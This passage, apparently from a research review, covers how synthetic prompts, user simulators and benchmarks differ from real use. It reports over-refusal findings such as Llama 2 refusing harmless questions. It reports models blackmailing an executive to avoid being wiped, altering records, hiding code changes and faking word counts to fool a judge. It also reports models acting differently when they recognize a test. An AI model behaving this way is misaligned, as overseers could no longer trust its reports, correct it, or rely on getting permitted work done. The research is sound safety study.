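| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.472 | 0.609 |

Simulators came relatively close to real users in what they asked for and the background they gave, but differed more in style and in how they responded during the conversation. Most simulators resembled one another, so using two of them may add little variety. Combining simulators with different strengths brought the mix closer to real users.

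In a preliminary experiment on writing tasks, the pretrained model Qwen3.5-4B-Base imitated users better than Qwen3.5-4B, which had received further training. A likely reason is that this further training teaches a model to write like an assistant, with the politeness and completeness that set GPT-4o apart from τ-bench's human customers. If so, an agent trained with a simulated user could pick up habits from the simulator's own assistant training. The experiment covered one pair of models and one kind of task, and it did not test whether the effect carries over to an agent.

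The two studies also give different results on which simulators are realistic. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, scored 0.247 on WildChat coding tasks, about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its index on τ-bench was only 46.9. A realistic simulator of people asking for code may therefore be a poor simulator of people returning a purchase.

### Whether the gap carries into training

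These comparisons cover how simulators behave, but they don't show whether training with them makes an assistant worse. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this by using RL to train an assistant in conversations with a model playing the user. The assistant earned higher rewards with that simulator, but people preferred it to its untrained version in only 50.6% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the training had no clear benefit for real users. The gains also did not fully carry over to simulators the assistant had not trained with, so developers could detect this problem early, and with little effort, by testing with an unfamiliar simulator.

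Another result is more encouraging. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, which trains agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and clarifying what someone wants. A mid-sized open model trained this way outperformed proprietary ones, and tests with real people confirmed the result. UserRL used its own tasks and reward design, so comparing this result with the earlier one doesn't show which feature of a simulator matters.

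*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that making the simulated users less helpful was not a sufficient remedy. It compared agents trained with users who supplied information readily and agents trained with users who left things out. On one test, the performance of small agents trained with the second kind dropped less when the user became less helpful, but this was because they did worse with helpful users to begin with, not because they did better with unhelpful ones. A method that makes the agent keep track of what the task requires and what is still missing worked better.

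### Agent tests compared with real work

Invented tasks can also differ from real ones in subject. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks with 1,016 US occupations. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the kinds of work in a government database. Two people who checked 90 of the matches agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

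The tests concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of employment, and mainly on programming within it. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. They attribute the focus on programming to convenience, since its tasks are easy to describe and a program can check the results. A small benchmark can still be broad. GDPval covers 47.8% of the work domains with 220 tasks, while SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software problems, covers 13.0% with 2,294.

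Employment is an imperfect standard for what agents should learn, because programmers may want to delegate more of their work than managers do, and programming helps with tasks in many other fields. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct standard, comparing benchmarks with 76,155 sessions from OpenClaw, an agent that people use to edit files, run commands and build software. It again uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this time to compare the mix of task types.

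| Benchmark | Divergence from OpenClaw sessions | Prompts that refer to an existing workspace |
|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 | 16.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 | 3.4% |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 0.0% |

RealClawBench's tasks come from these sessions, so it should be the closest match to them, but it was also the closest match to 11,638 later sessions that supplied none of its tasks. WebArena scored 1 because its web tasks fall outside the categories that the researchers derived from OpenClaw. OpenClaw's users are one particular group, so the score does not show that WebArena's tasks are unrealistic.

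Even RealClawBench does not preserve requests as people typed them. Lv and colleagues rewrote each message to stand alone, which may partly explain why the prompts refer so often to files and workspaces. They also excluded tasks that called for subjective judgment, and only 281 tasks remained at the end. Starting from real sessions improved the mix of topics, but the finished tasks are still fully stated and checkable.

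A skewed set of benchmarks shows what developers aim at and can measure. It doesn't show what a model has learned, because agents may train on a much broader or narrower range of tasks than the benchmarks contain. DeepSeek's counts of its agent tasks are better evidence about training, and they show a similar preference for convenient subjects: searching, fixing software and running code made up 95% of the tasks.

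### Which skills transfer

Developers who use synthetic tasks can reply that an agent doesn't need realistic practice if the skills carry over. Castellani and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on trajectories from their invented tools, then tested them on two sets of tasks based on real software. BFCL Live uses working online services, and API-Bank has working versions of 73 common services.

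| Model size | BFCL Live, before | BFCL Live, after | API-Bank, before | API-Bank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8% | 20.5% | 59.1% | 66.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 39.3% | 40.9% | 61.1% | 68.6% |
| 4 billion | 43.2% | 53.8% | 76.1% | 81.3% |

Every score rose, so at least some skills learned with invented tools transfer to real ones. The starting models had only gone through pretraining, so part of the gain may come from learning the format of a tool call. The researchers did not train a comparison model on an equal amount of real tool use.

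In DeepSeek's experiment, RL on the invented general tasks alone substantially improved an early version of V3.2 on three tests of tool use. V3.2-Exp, whose agent training used real tools but covered only search and code, showed no such improvement. Task variety may therefore matter more than whether the tools are real, though the models could also differ in other ways. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, trained in their simulated environments, beat a 32-billion-parameter model on several agent tests.

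Some of these tests, however, also use simulated users. For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, DeepSeek had V3.2 play both the customer and the agent. An agent may do better with a customer that writes the way it does. The evidence that agents learn to deal with people is therefore weaker than the evidence that they learn to choose and operate unfamiliar tools, which is fairly strong.

### Tasks built from observed work

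By late 2026, some developers had begun to build tasks from records of agents at work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes programming tasks based on sessions by the company's employees and outside partners. DeepSeek kept the sessions that were very complex or in which the model had done badly. It also collected complaints and failures reported by employees and recreated the circumstances so that the model could practice on them. This was a clear change from V3.2, whose agent prompts had not come from real interactions. But employees of an AI company know what agents can do and may ask for different things than the public does, and they report failures only on jobs they have thought of giving to an agent.

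*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes another source of tasks, the "skills" that users write and share to show agents how to do a particular job. Each skill describes a real workflow and the tools it needs, and a model turns it into training tasks. Shared skills come from a wider group than one company's staff, although the people who write them are probably experienced users.

Records of agents can also show which techniques the training data lacks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorPilot*, used a model to identify 100 recurring behaviors in public trajectories, such as recovering from an error or finding a customer's ID and using it to look up an order. They then generated tasks that require chosen combinations of these behaviors. After each round of training, they divided the next batch of tasks according to

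share for a behavior = its failure rate / sum of all failure rates

so a behavior that fails half the time gets five times as many new tasks as one that fails a tenth of the time. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B improved from 27.8 to 40.6 on average across three benchmarks, overtaking the 35.9 of the four times larger Qwen3-32B. The behaviors come from what agents already do, however, and the requests are still synthetic. The method can fill gaps in an agent's technique, but it has no way to discover a job that nobody has tried to delegate.

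Researchers are also basing simulated users on real users' recorded sessions. *SWE-WhatIf* (November 2026) builds 89 programming tasks from such sessions, each with a simulator that models what the original user wanted and how they reacted. It includes only sessions in which the user objected to something the agent did, because one of its tests uses those objections. This leaves out users who were satisfied or gave up without complaining.

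## Behaviors that developers want and users do not request

Once people use an agent for real work, its developers can build training tasks from those sessions. Some behaviors may never produce such sessions, because people don't ask a chatbot to refuse their requests, admit that it cut corners, or refrain from blackmail when it has the opportunity. Developers have to invent the situations that call for these behaviors, and they may never learn from real usage what they got wrong.

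### Refusals triggered by words

People send chatbots harmful requests, as WildChat shows, but a developer can't responsibly wait for them before teaching a model to refuse. An early version of GPT-4 answered such requests helpfully, so OpenAI trained later versions to refuse them. Developers found many of these weaknesses through red-teaming, in which people write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers.

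Some of the resulting models also refused harmless requests. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 responded that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured this over-refusal with 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill time at an airport, that share words with harmful ones. It also included 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing the harmless questions as little as possible, for example by replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

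| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts partly refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Without its system prompt, Llama 2 refused as many harmful prompts as GPT-4 but far more harmless ones, so safety did not require heavy over-refusal. Llama 2 did worst when a question used violent words in an innocent setting such as a video game. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of 25 such questions and partly refused the other, even though it usually identified the question as being about a game.

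Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words rather than to the meaning of the whole prompt. If "killing" appeared almost only in harmful prompts during Llama 2's safety training, the word would have become an annotation artifact, much as "nobody" became a clue for contradictions in SNLI. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

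The Mistral results suggest that safety prompts are only one cause. Mistral deliberately released its model without moderation, yet a system prompt emphasizing safety raised its rate of full refusals on harmless prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%. The model may have learned to associate these words with danger during pretraining.

Current models do much better on these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and describes the classic over-refusal sets as "close to saturated", which leaves little room for improvement. But the older test sets have been public for years, so developers can train on similar prompts. Using an automated search, Murray and colleagues still found unwarranted refusals in most of the late-2025 models they tested.

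Newer tests also move from everyday words to specialist work. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research. It adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse, because a model that refuses nothing would also have a low refusal rate.

### Training against a test of blackmail

A model can refuse a request in one message, but an agent may face a temptation that nobody mentioned to it. In one fictional test by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model with his superiors' approval. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

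*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. The researchers considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, whether it had spread from training on other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap, and they came to favor the last explanation. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and it did not cover a model acting through tools. When a situation falls outside the safety data, they suggest, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what AIs in fiction tend to do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

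Kutasov and colleagues first trained on more dilemmas of the same kind. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted, and used them for SFT. To improve the answers, they then added instructions to the system prompt during generation, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant now explained its ethical reasons for resisting, whereas before it had often just carried on with its work.

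In a different training set, the user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice, and the AI itself is never tempted. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, suggests different levels of approval for different risks, and recommends involving the people responsible for operations.

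The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over the three types of scenario.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, assistant also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
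| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on it also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not substantially improve the audit score.

Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

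### Documents and stories in place of prompts

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training data that contains no user requests. Models wrote articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, as well as stories about AIs that live up to it. The researchers trained a pretrained model on this material, then on a small set of general chat examples. With a large set of documents that emphasized stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The remaining rate is higher than in the table, but these experiments used a different starting point and measured only blackmail.

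Many of the stories showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation, setting boundaries or coping with criticism, with a narrator describing its thoughts. None targeted blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

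Writing documents doesn't require inventing a realistic request, but the writer still has to make up other details. Anthropic instructs the generator never to use the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah or Emily, because the generator overuses common names. Anthropic also asks for some documents that criticize the constitution, to vary the tone of the collection.

The form of the prompts mattered even when the requests did not change. For RL, the researchers took existing chats in which users make harmful requests and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Mixing in these versions made the model improve faster on the blackmail test and related tests. The effect was small but significant, and it is unusually clear evidence that the context around a seed prompt affects how far a behavior generalizes.

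### When seed prompts resemble their own test

A developer who invents both the training prompts and the test can easily give them the same features. A good score may then mean only that the model has learned to handle that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can hide a problem from the test without removing much of it elsewhere, but they think it makes sense for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular trick.

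The answers differed as well as the prompts, so the comparison doesn't prove that dissimilar prompts are better. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice data with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, training on the advice data left misbehavior at 19%. Training on dilemmas like those in the test left it at about 3%. The dilemma answers also came from added instructions but weren't rewritten this way. The dilemma set was about ten times larger, so this comparison is uneven too. It still suggests that training on prompts that resemble the test improves results on it, and that the advice data succeeded largely because of its answers.

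Rewriting the prompts had much less effect. Anthropic's staff noticed that the invented users greeted the assistant with "Hi there", introduced themselves by name, and sent long, well-organized messages with more background than a real person would give, so they told Claude to rewrite the prompts to remove these habits. Skipping this step raised misbehavior only from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. But the test scenarios are also invented, so they are a poor test of whether more natural prompts would help with real users.

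De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, give a simpler example of how a behavior can stay tied to the topic of its seed prompts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 150 simple math problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. When every training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%.

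Stating the rule therefore helped the behavior spread, as *Teaching Claude Why* would predict. But a sentence that said only that the question was one of a larger set of problems, and had nothing to do with boxes, raised the figure to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Successful training on a reason is therefore not proof that the model understood it.

### How far alignment training carries over

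Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment about the company's experience, not the result of one experiment. It is compatible with the earlier findings, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many datasets to find a few that generalized well, and they warned that their tests could miss other failures.

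After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic tested agents in a wide range of new simulated workplaces and again found harmful behavior. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript, and coached a person who was acting on their behalf.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report a more encouraging result. They had AI agents devise training methods and data for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, and let the agents check their progress on public tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So aiming at a test does not always produce a narrow fix. Each agent had to improve several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities, which may have ruled out some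 shortcuts. Researchers also already knew how to measure the ten problems, which is not true of an agent's conduct in a situation nobody has thought of.

### Training models to confess

Admitting a fault differs from refusing or resisting because the developer can ask for it after any answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that uses a second output, called a confession. After the model answers a user, a system message tells it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a violation.

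One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences even though the real counts were different, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

The confession method reduces the cold start to a single prompt that OpenAI writes. Users never have to ask for a confession, and the tasks that precede it can come from elsewhere. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the judge does not need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule, so developers can add confessions to their ordinary RL tasks instead of relying on specially written temptations. Barak, Wu and colleagues expect this to prevent the model from learning to be honest only in situations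 that look like safety tests. OpenAI had tried the method only on a small scale, so using it in ordinary RL tasks remained a plan.

The argument for training models to confess is that an honest confession takes less effort to make convincing than a lie. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might again fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission is easy to support with evidence and might convince the judge 90% of the time. Honesty then earns more reward on average, even with an imperfect judge. In an experiment with a weak judge, the model increasingly deceived it about sentence lengths, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all the failures.

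This reasoning is weaker when a fault is hard to demonstrate. If the model reports that everything is fine, the judge may have to check the whole answer to verify this, which is the difficulty confessions were supposed to avoid.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on scenarios designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke a rule and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of them, for example, it would have failed to confess roughly one violation in eleven.

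Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The main change was that the model more often stated outright that it had failed an objective, where it had previously said it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. After the training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without giving that as the reason. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer honestly about the listed instructions and still not reveal a problem that the developer did not think to ask about.

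### What later training erodes

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it one of these behaviors. Later training on other data can cause wash-out, in which the model loses the behavior. If users never request the behavior, ordinary training data will do little to maintain it.

De la Fuente and Conmy studied wash-out using Model Spec Midtraining, a two-stage method from May 2026. The model first trains on synthetic documents about a specification, which describes how it should think and behave. It then goes through SFT on example answers that follow the specification. Here the specification was a philosophy of impermanence, which should make the model less inclined to protect itself. Claude Opus wrote the example answers, and the model being trained was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The researchers measured how often the model chose murder and how often it secretly removed data in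 simulated scenarios, then averaged the two rates. Without this training, the average was between 40% and 46%.

They took two finished models, one with both stages and one with only SFT, and trained them further on generic requests that Qwen had answered itself. They then measured the loss as

share lost = (rate after later training − rate before it) / (rate of the original model − rate before it)

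For example, if alignment training had reduced harmful actions from 40% to 10% and later training raised them to 25%, the model would have lost half of the improvement. At the worst point, the model with only SFT had lost 88% of the improvement, compared with 39% for the model that had also trained on documents. The later examples were harmless and unrelated to the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy ran each sequence only once, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

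Training on Claude's answers had lowered Qwen's performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. To repair this, the researchers used replay, which here meant adding 2,956 generic requests in the style of the Alpaca dataset, with Qwen's own answers, alongside 9,963 philosophy examples. The timing of the generic examples made a large difference.

| Training | Correct on GPQA | Harmful actions |
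|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 70% | 40–46% |
| Philosophy examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Philosophy examples, then replay | 71% | 41% |
| Philosophy examples and replay mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |

Replay restored the science score whether the two kinds of data were mixed from the start or used in sequence, but the model kept its good conduct only when they were mixed. The sequential result comes from a separate, older run, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by measurement differences alone.

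The source of the answers mattered more than the prompts for restoring the science score. When Claude Sonnet answered the same 2,956 requests, Qwen's score did not recover, although its conduct stayed good. The choice of prompts did affect how well the behavior survived the same later training in another experiment, where the researchers mixed in either Alpaca-style prompts or the general instructions used in Model Spec Midtraining. Most versions had only one run, and the researchers consider the results too tentative to rank the methods.

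Kutasov and colleagues found more durable effects. They trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution and then with SFT, and its advantage persisted through RL. But that RL used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it reinforced the behavior. In the Qwen experiments, the later training was only SFT on unrelated data, and nobody has put both kinds of model through the same later training.

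If a few thousand ordinary examples can undo most of what a model learned from nearly 10,000 philosophy examples, this wash-out might also remove unwanted habits the model picked up by accident from the seed prompts. De la Fuente and Conmy did not measure such habits.

### Whether models recognize staged scenarios

Many of these results come from invented scenarios, and a model that recognizes one may behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognizes the test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Kutasov and colleagues' suggestion that Claude thought the blackmail test was fiction would be an example of the second.

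Models can often distinguish test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate the two. At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every test prompt ranks above every real one. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about the difference, but this doesn't prove that the models act on it.

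Hand-written tests seem to be the easiest for models to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared them with real and simulated use of GPT-5.2. It measured how well the model could identify a test when asked, how often it mentioned being tested for alignment, and how often it reasoned about how it would be judged. All three rates were substantially higher on the hand-written tests. Simulated use was much closer to real use, with every rate within a factor of 2.6.

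Not all safety tests stand out from real prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often on most of its developer's safety tests as on real prompts. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The developer warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. This concern is growing because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

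Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and sometimes took more when researchers removed that reasoning. Those tests probably made the models look safer than they were. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites studies that suggest a smaller problem. In one, only 5 of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. In another, mentioning a test had only a limited effect on what a model did.

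More realistic details can make a scenario harder to recognize as a test, but they may not be enough. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the simulated surroundings from clues in the task itself. Developers can make the surroundings more realistic, for example with tools and files that look like those in real use. The task is harder to disguise because many of the dangers researchers want to test arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A model that knows how people use it could reasonably suspect a test from the request alone.

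## How early training choices reach later users

Seed prompts could affect people who never see them. Suppose a company's staff write the seed prompts for an AI travel agent as complete requests, with the destination, dates and budget in one message. The model learns to handle these well but gets little practice with vague requests. Users who start vaguely get poor results, so they learn to send complete requests or stop asking. The company then concludes from its logs that people like to send complete requests, and trains the next model on such requests.

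The example is hypothetical, but researchers have studied each step. Earlier experiments with real and invented prompts found that models trained on different prompts end up with different strengths. Developers train models on users' requests, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. It is harder to measure how much people adjust their requests to a model, because those requests also change for other reasons.

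### How quickly people adapt to a model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested this with a randomized experiment in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They showed 1,893 online participants a picture and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible with an image generator. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others the more capable DALL-E 3, but none knew which model they had. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the top fifth earned a bonus.

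The DALL-E 3 group produced closer copies. To find out how much of this was due to the model, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. If Q is the average similarity to the target picture, the total gain has two parts:

total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

The better model alone accounted for 51% of the total gain. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to DALL-E 3, which they did within minutes by trial and error. In a third group, GPT-4 secretly rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, which reduced the gain by 58%.

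Every participant had a fixed target, so the experiment measured how people word requests but not what they choose to ask for. The two models differed in general ability as well as in the prompts used to train them.

### Habits that form in the first few sessions

People using a chatbot for their own purposes have no bonus to win, and they adapt much less. To study the habits of WildChat users, Zhu and colleagues used a dataset that splits each opening message into the request, any background material, any role given to the model, and the remaining wording. If a message asks for a Python program and explains its purpose, the remaining wording might be just "please" and two empty slots where the request and explanation were. Researchers can then compare how the same person asks for a program and for a poem.

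They then converted the wording and the requests into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. A text counted as a new type if it was far enough from everything the user had written before. For the 2,032 most regular users, the average number of types after i sessions closely followed two curves:

types of request ≈ 0.645 × i + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 × ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

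After 20 sessions, these formulas give about 14 types of request but only 3.5 types of wording. People kept finding new uses for the chatbot while phrasing their requests in much the same way.

The researchers also tracked 13 words and phrases, including "can you", "help" and "thank". Regular users who had used one of them in their first five sessions were 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely to use it in a later session as those who had not. Some of this persistence would appear in any text, since the same comparison gave ratios of 2.2 for the letter "b" and 2.4 for a comma. The researchers gave each user a separate baseline in their statistical adjustment, but this can't fully distinguish an early habit from a lasting trait such as politeness.

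Another result suggests that the model had only a weak influence on users' wording. If certain phrases had clearly worked better with ChatGPT, different users should have drifted toward them, but their wording did not become more alike. Zhu and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost any wording, so people get little sign that different wording would work better.

The 246 people who used both models returned to trying new phrasings when they moved to GPT-4. The wording of their first GPT-4 sessions differed from that of their last GPT-3.5 sessions about as much as a beginner's early attempts differ from one another. These people had chosen to try GPT-4, so they may have been more curious than most. Still, any lasting effect on users' wording would have to survive each such change of model.

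### New users change demand more than old ones

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot who first appeared between April and September 2024. It sampled users with different levels of activity and compared the first quarter of each user's active days with the last. Message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose 6% to 10%. The share of completed tasks rose 0% to 2%, but this measure is unreliable. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

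Changes in the whole population of users were about three times as large. In a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. If people had been learning, the same trends should have appeared within each person's history, but they were weak or absent. Instead, people who started later behaved differently from the beginning. The population trends appeared even among people who used Copilot on four days or fewer and had little time to learn.

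Demand for a new behavior may therefore come mainly from new users. After a developer fixes a weakness, existing users may keep avoiding the tasks it affected, but new users never learned to avoid them. In a growing service, this would weaken the influence of the original seed prompts. In the toy model, g would be lower for new users than for existing ones. Once a service stops growing, existing users' habits would have more influence on demand. Neither study tested this directly, because neither compared models trained on different prompts.

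Šekrst and Karlić also found fewer polite expressions in their ChatGPT prompts from 2025 than in those from 2023. People who start out saying "please" tend to keep saying it, so the later sample may simply include more people who never did.

However, someone's first prompt to a new service may reflect years of using Google or another company's chatbot. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found that experienced search engine users were less likely to try alternative phrasings in a chat-based search task, while frequent ChatGPT users experimented more.

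### Whose requests become training data

Developers who want real prompts often use WildChat because it is public and large. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a newer version of it, collected up to August 2024, with their Copilot data. The table shows each subject's share of conversations among people active on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
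| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's heavy users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the subjects of WildChat conversations and those of Copilot's least active users was 0.28, compared with 0.19 for its most active users. This is probably because WildChat's free chatbots were on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers. Some of the conversations also came from people running the same prompt template repeatedly, for example to translate texts.

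Bing Copilot is a biased standard because it is attached to a search engine and attracts people who want to look something up. But the gap between it and WildChat is large, and Hicke and Tomlinson note that others have used WildChat both to fine-tune models and to build benchmarks. A model trained on WildChat gets many examples of code and fiction and very few of travel plans. If the benchmark also comes from WildChat, the developer won't notice the imbalance. The skew also limits the findings of Zhu and colleagues, although the Copilot study reached a similar conclusion about habits with a broader group of users.

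### Whether suggested prompts change what people ask

Many chatbots show example prompts that people can tap instead of typing. Like the presets in OpenAI's Playground, these prompts could put a developer's ideas directly into the usage logs.

People respond to better suggestions. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) tested several methods for writing suggestions on the chat assistant Cici for seven days, giving each method 5% of the traffic. The best method raised the click rate on suggestions by 34% over the baseline. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) judges personalized opening suggestions by clicks, sessions and days of use. It also counts how many people start a conversation, including those who start by tapping a suggestion. These measures are useful to a company that wants more activity, but they don't show whether suggestions change what people later type on their own.

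*Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) reports an experiment in which some students in a graduate robotics course used ChatGPT through a structured interface while others used the ordinary one. A higher share of the prompts written in the structured interface were clear and of a kind associated with better learning. In the next session everyone used ordinary ChatGPT, and the difference disappeared. The structure also seems to have put some students off, since 46% of those using it wrote three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of the others. With fewer than 60 students, the experiment could have missed a small lasting effect.

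Examples that aren't prompts can still influence the prompts people write. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people saw an example solution before working on a design task, and the images they generated shared features with it. The researchers think people copied the example when writing their prompts, even though some said they tried to avoid the example later, while sketching.

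A service's interface may matter as well. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (2023) compared prompt logs from two image generators. People seemed less inclined to write a new prompt when they could easily get many different images from one. But the two services also had different users, so the interface may not be the cause.

A developer who trains on logs should at least know which requests people typed. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that offers six follow-up questions after each typed question and also displays questions from other users. The chatbot's logs record whether each question was tapped or typed. Without such labels, a developer could mistake questions written by its own model for evidence of what people want. Researchers could also use these labels to check whether people who tap one kind of question later type similar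 ones.

### How chatbots' words enter human speech

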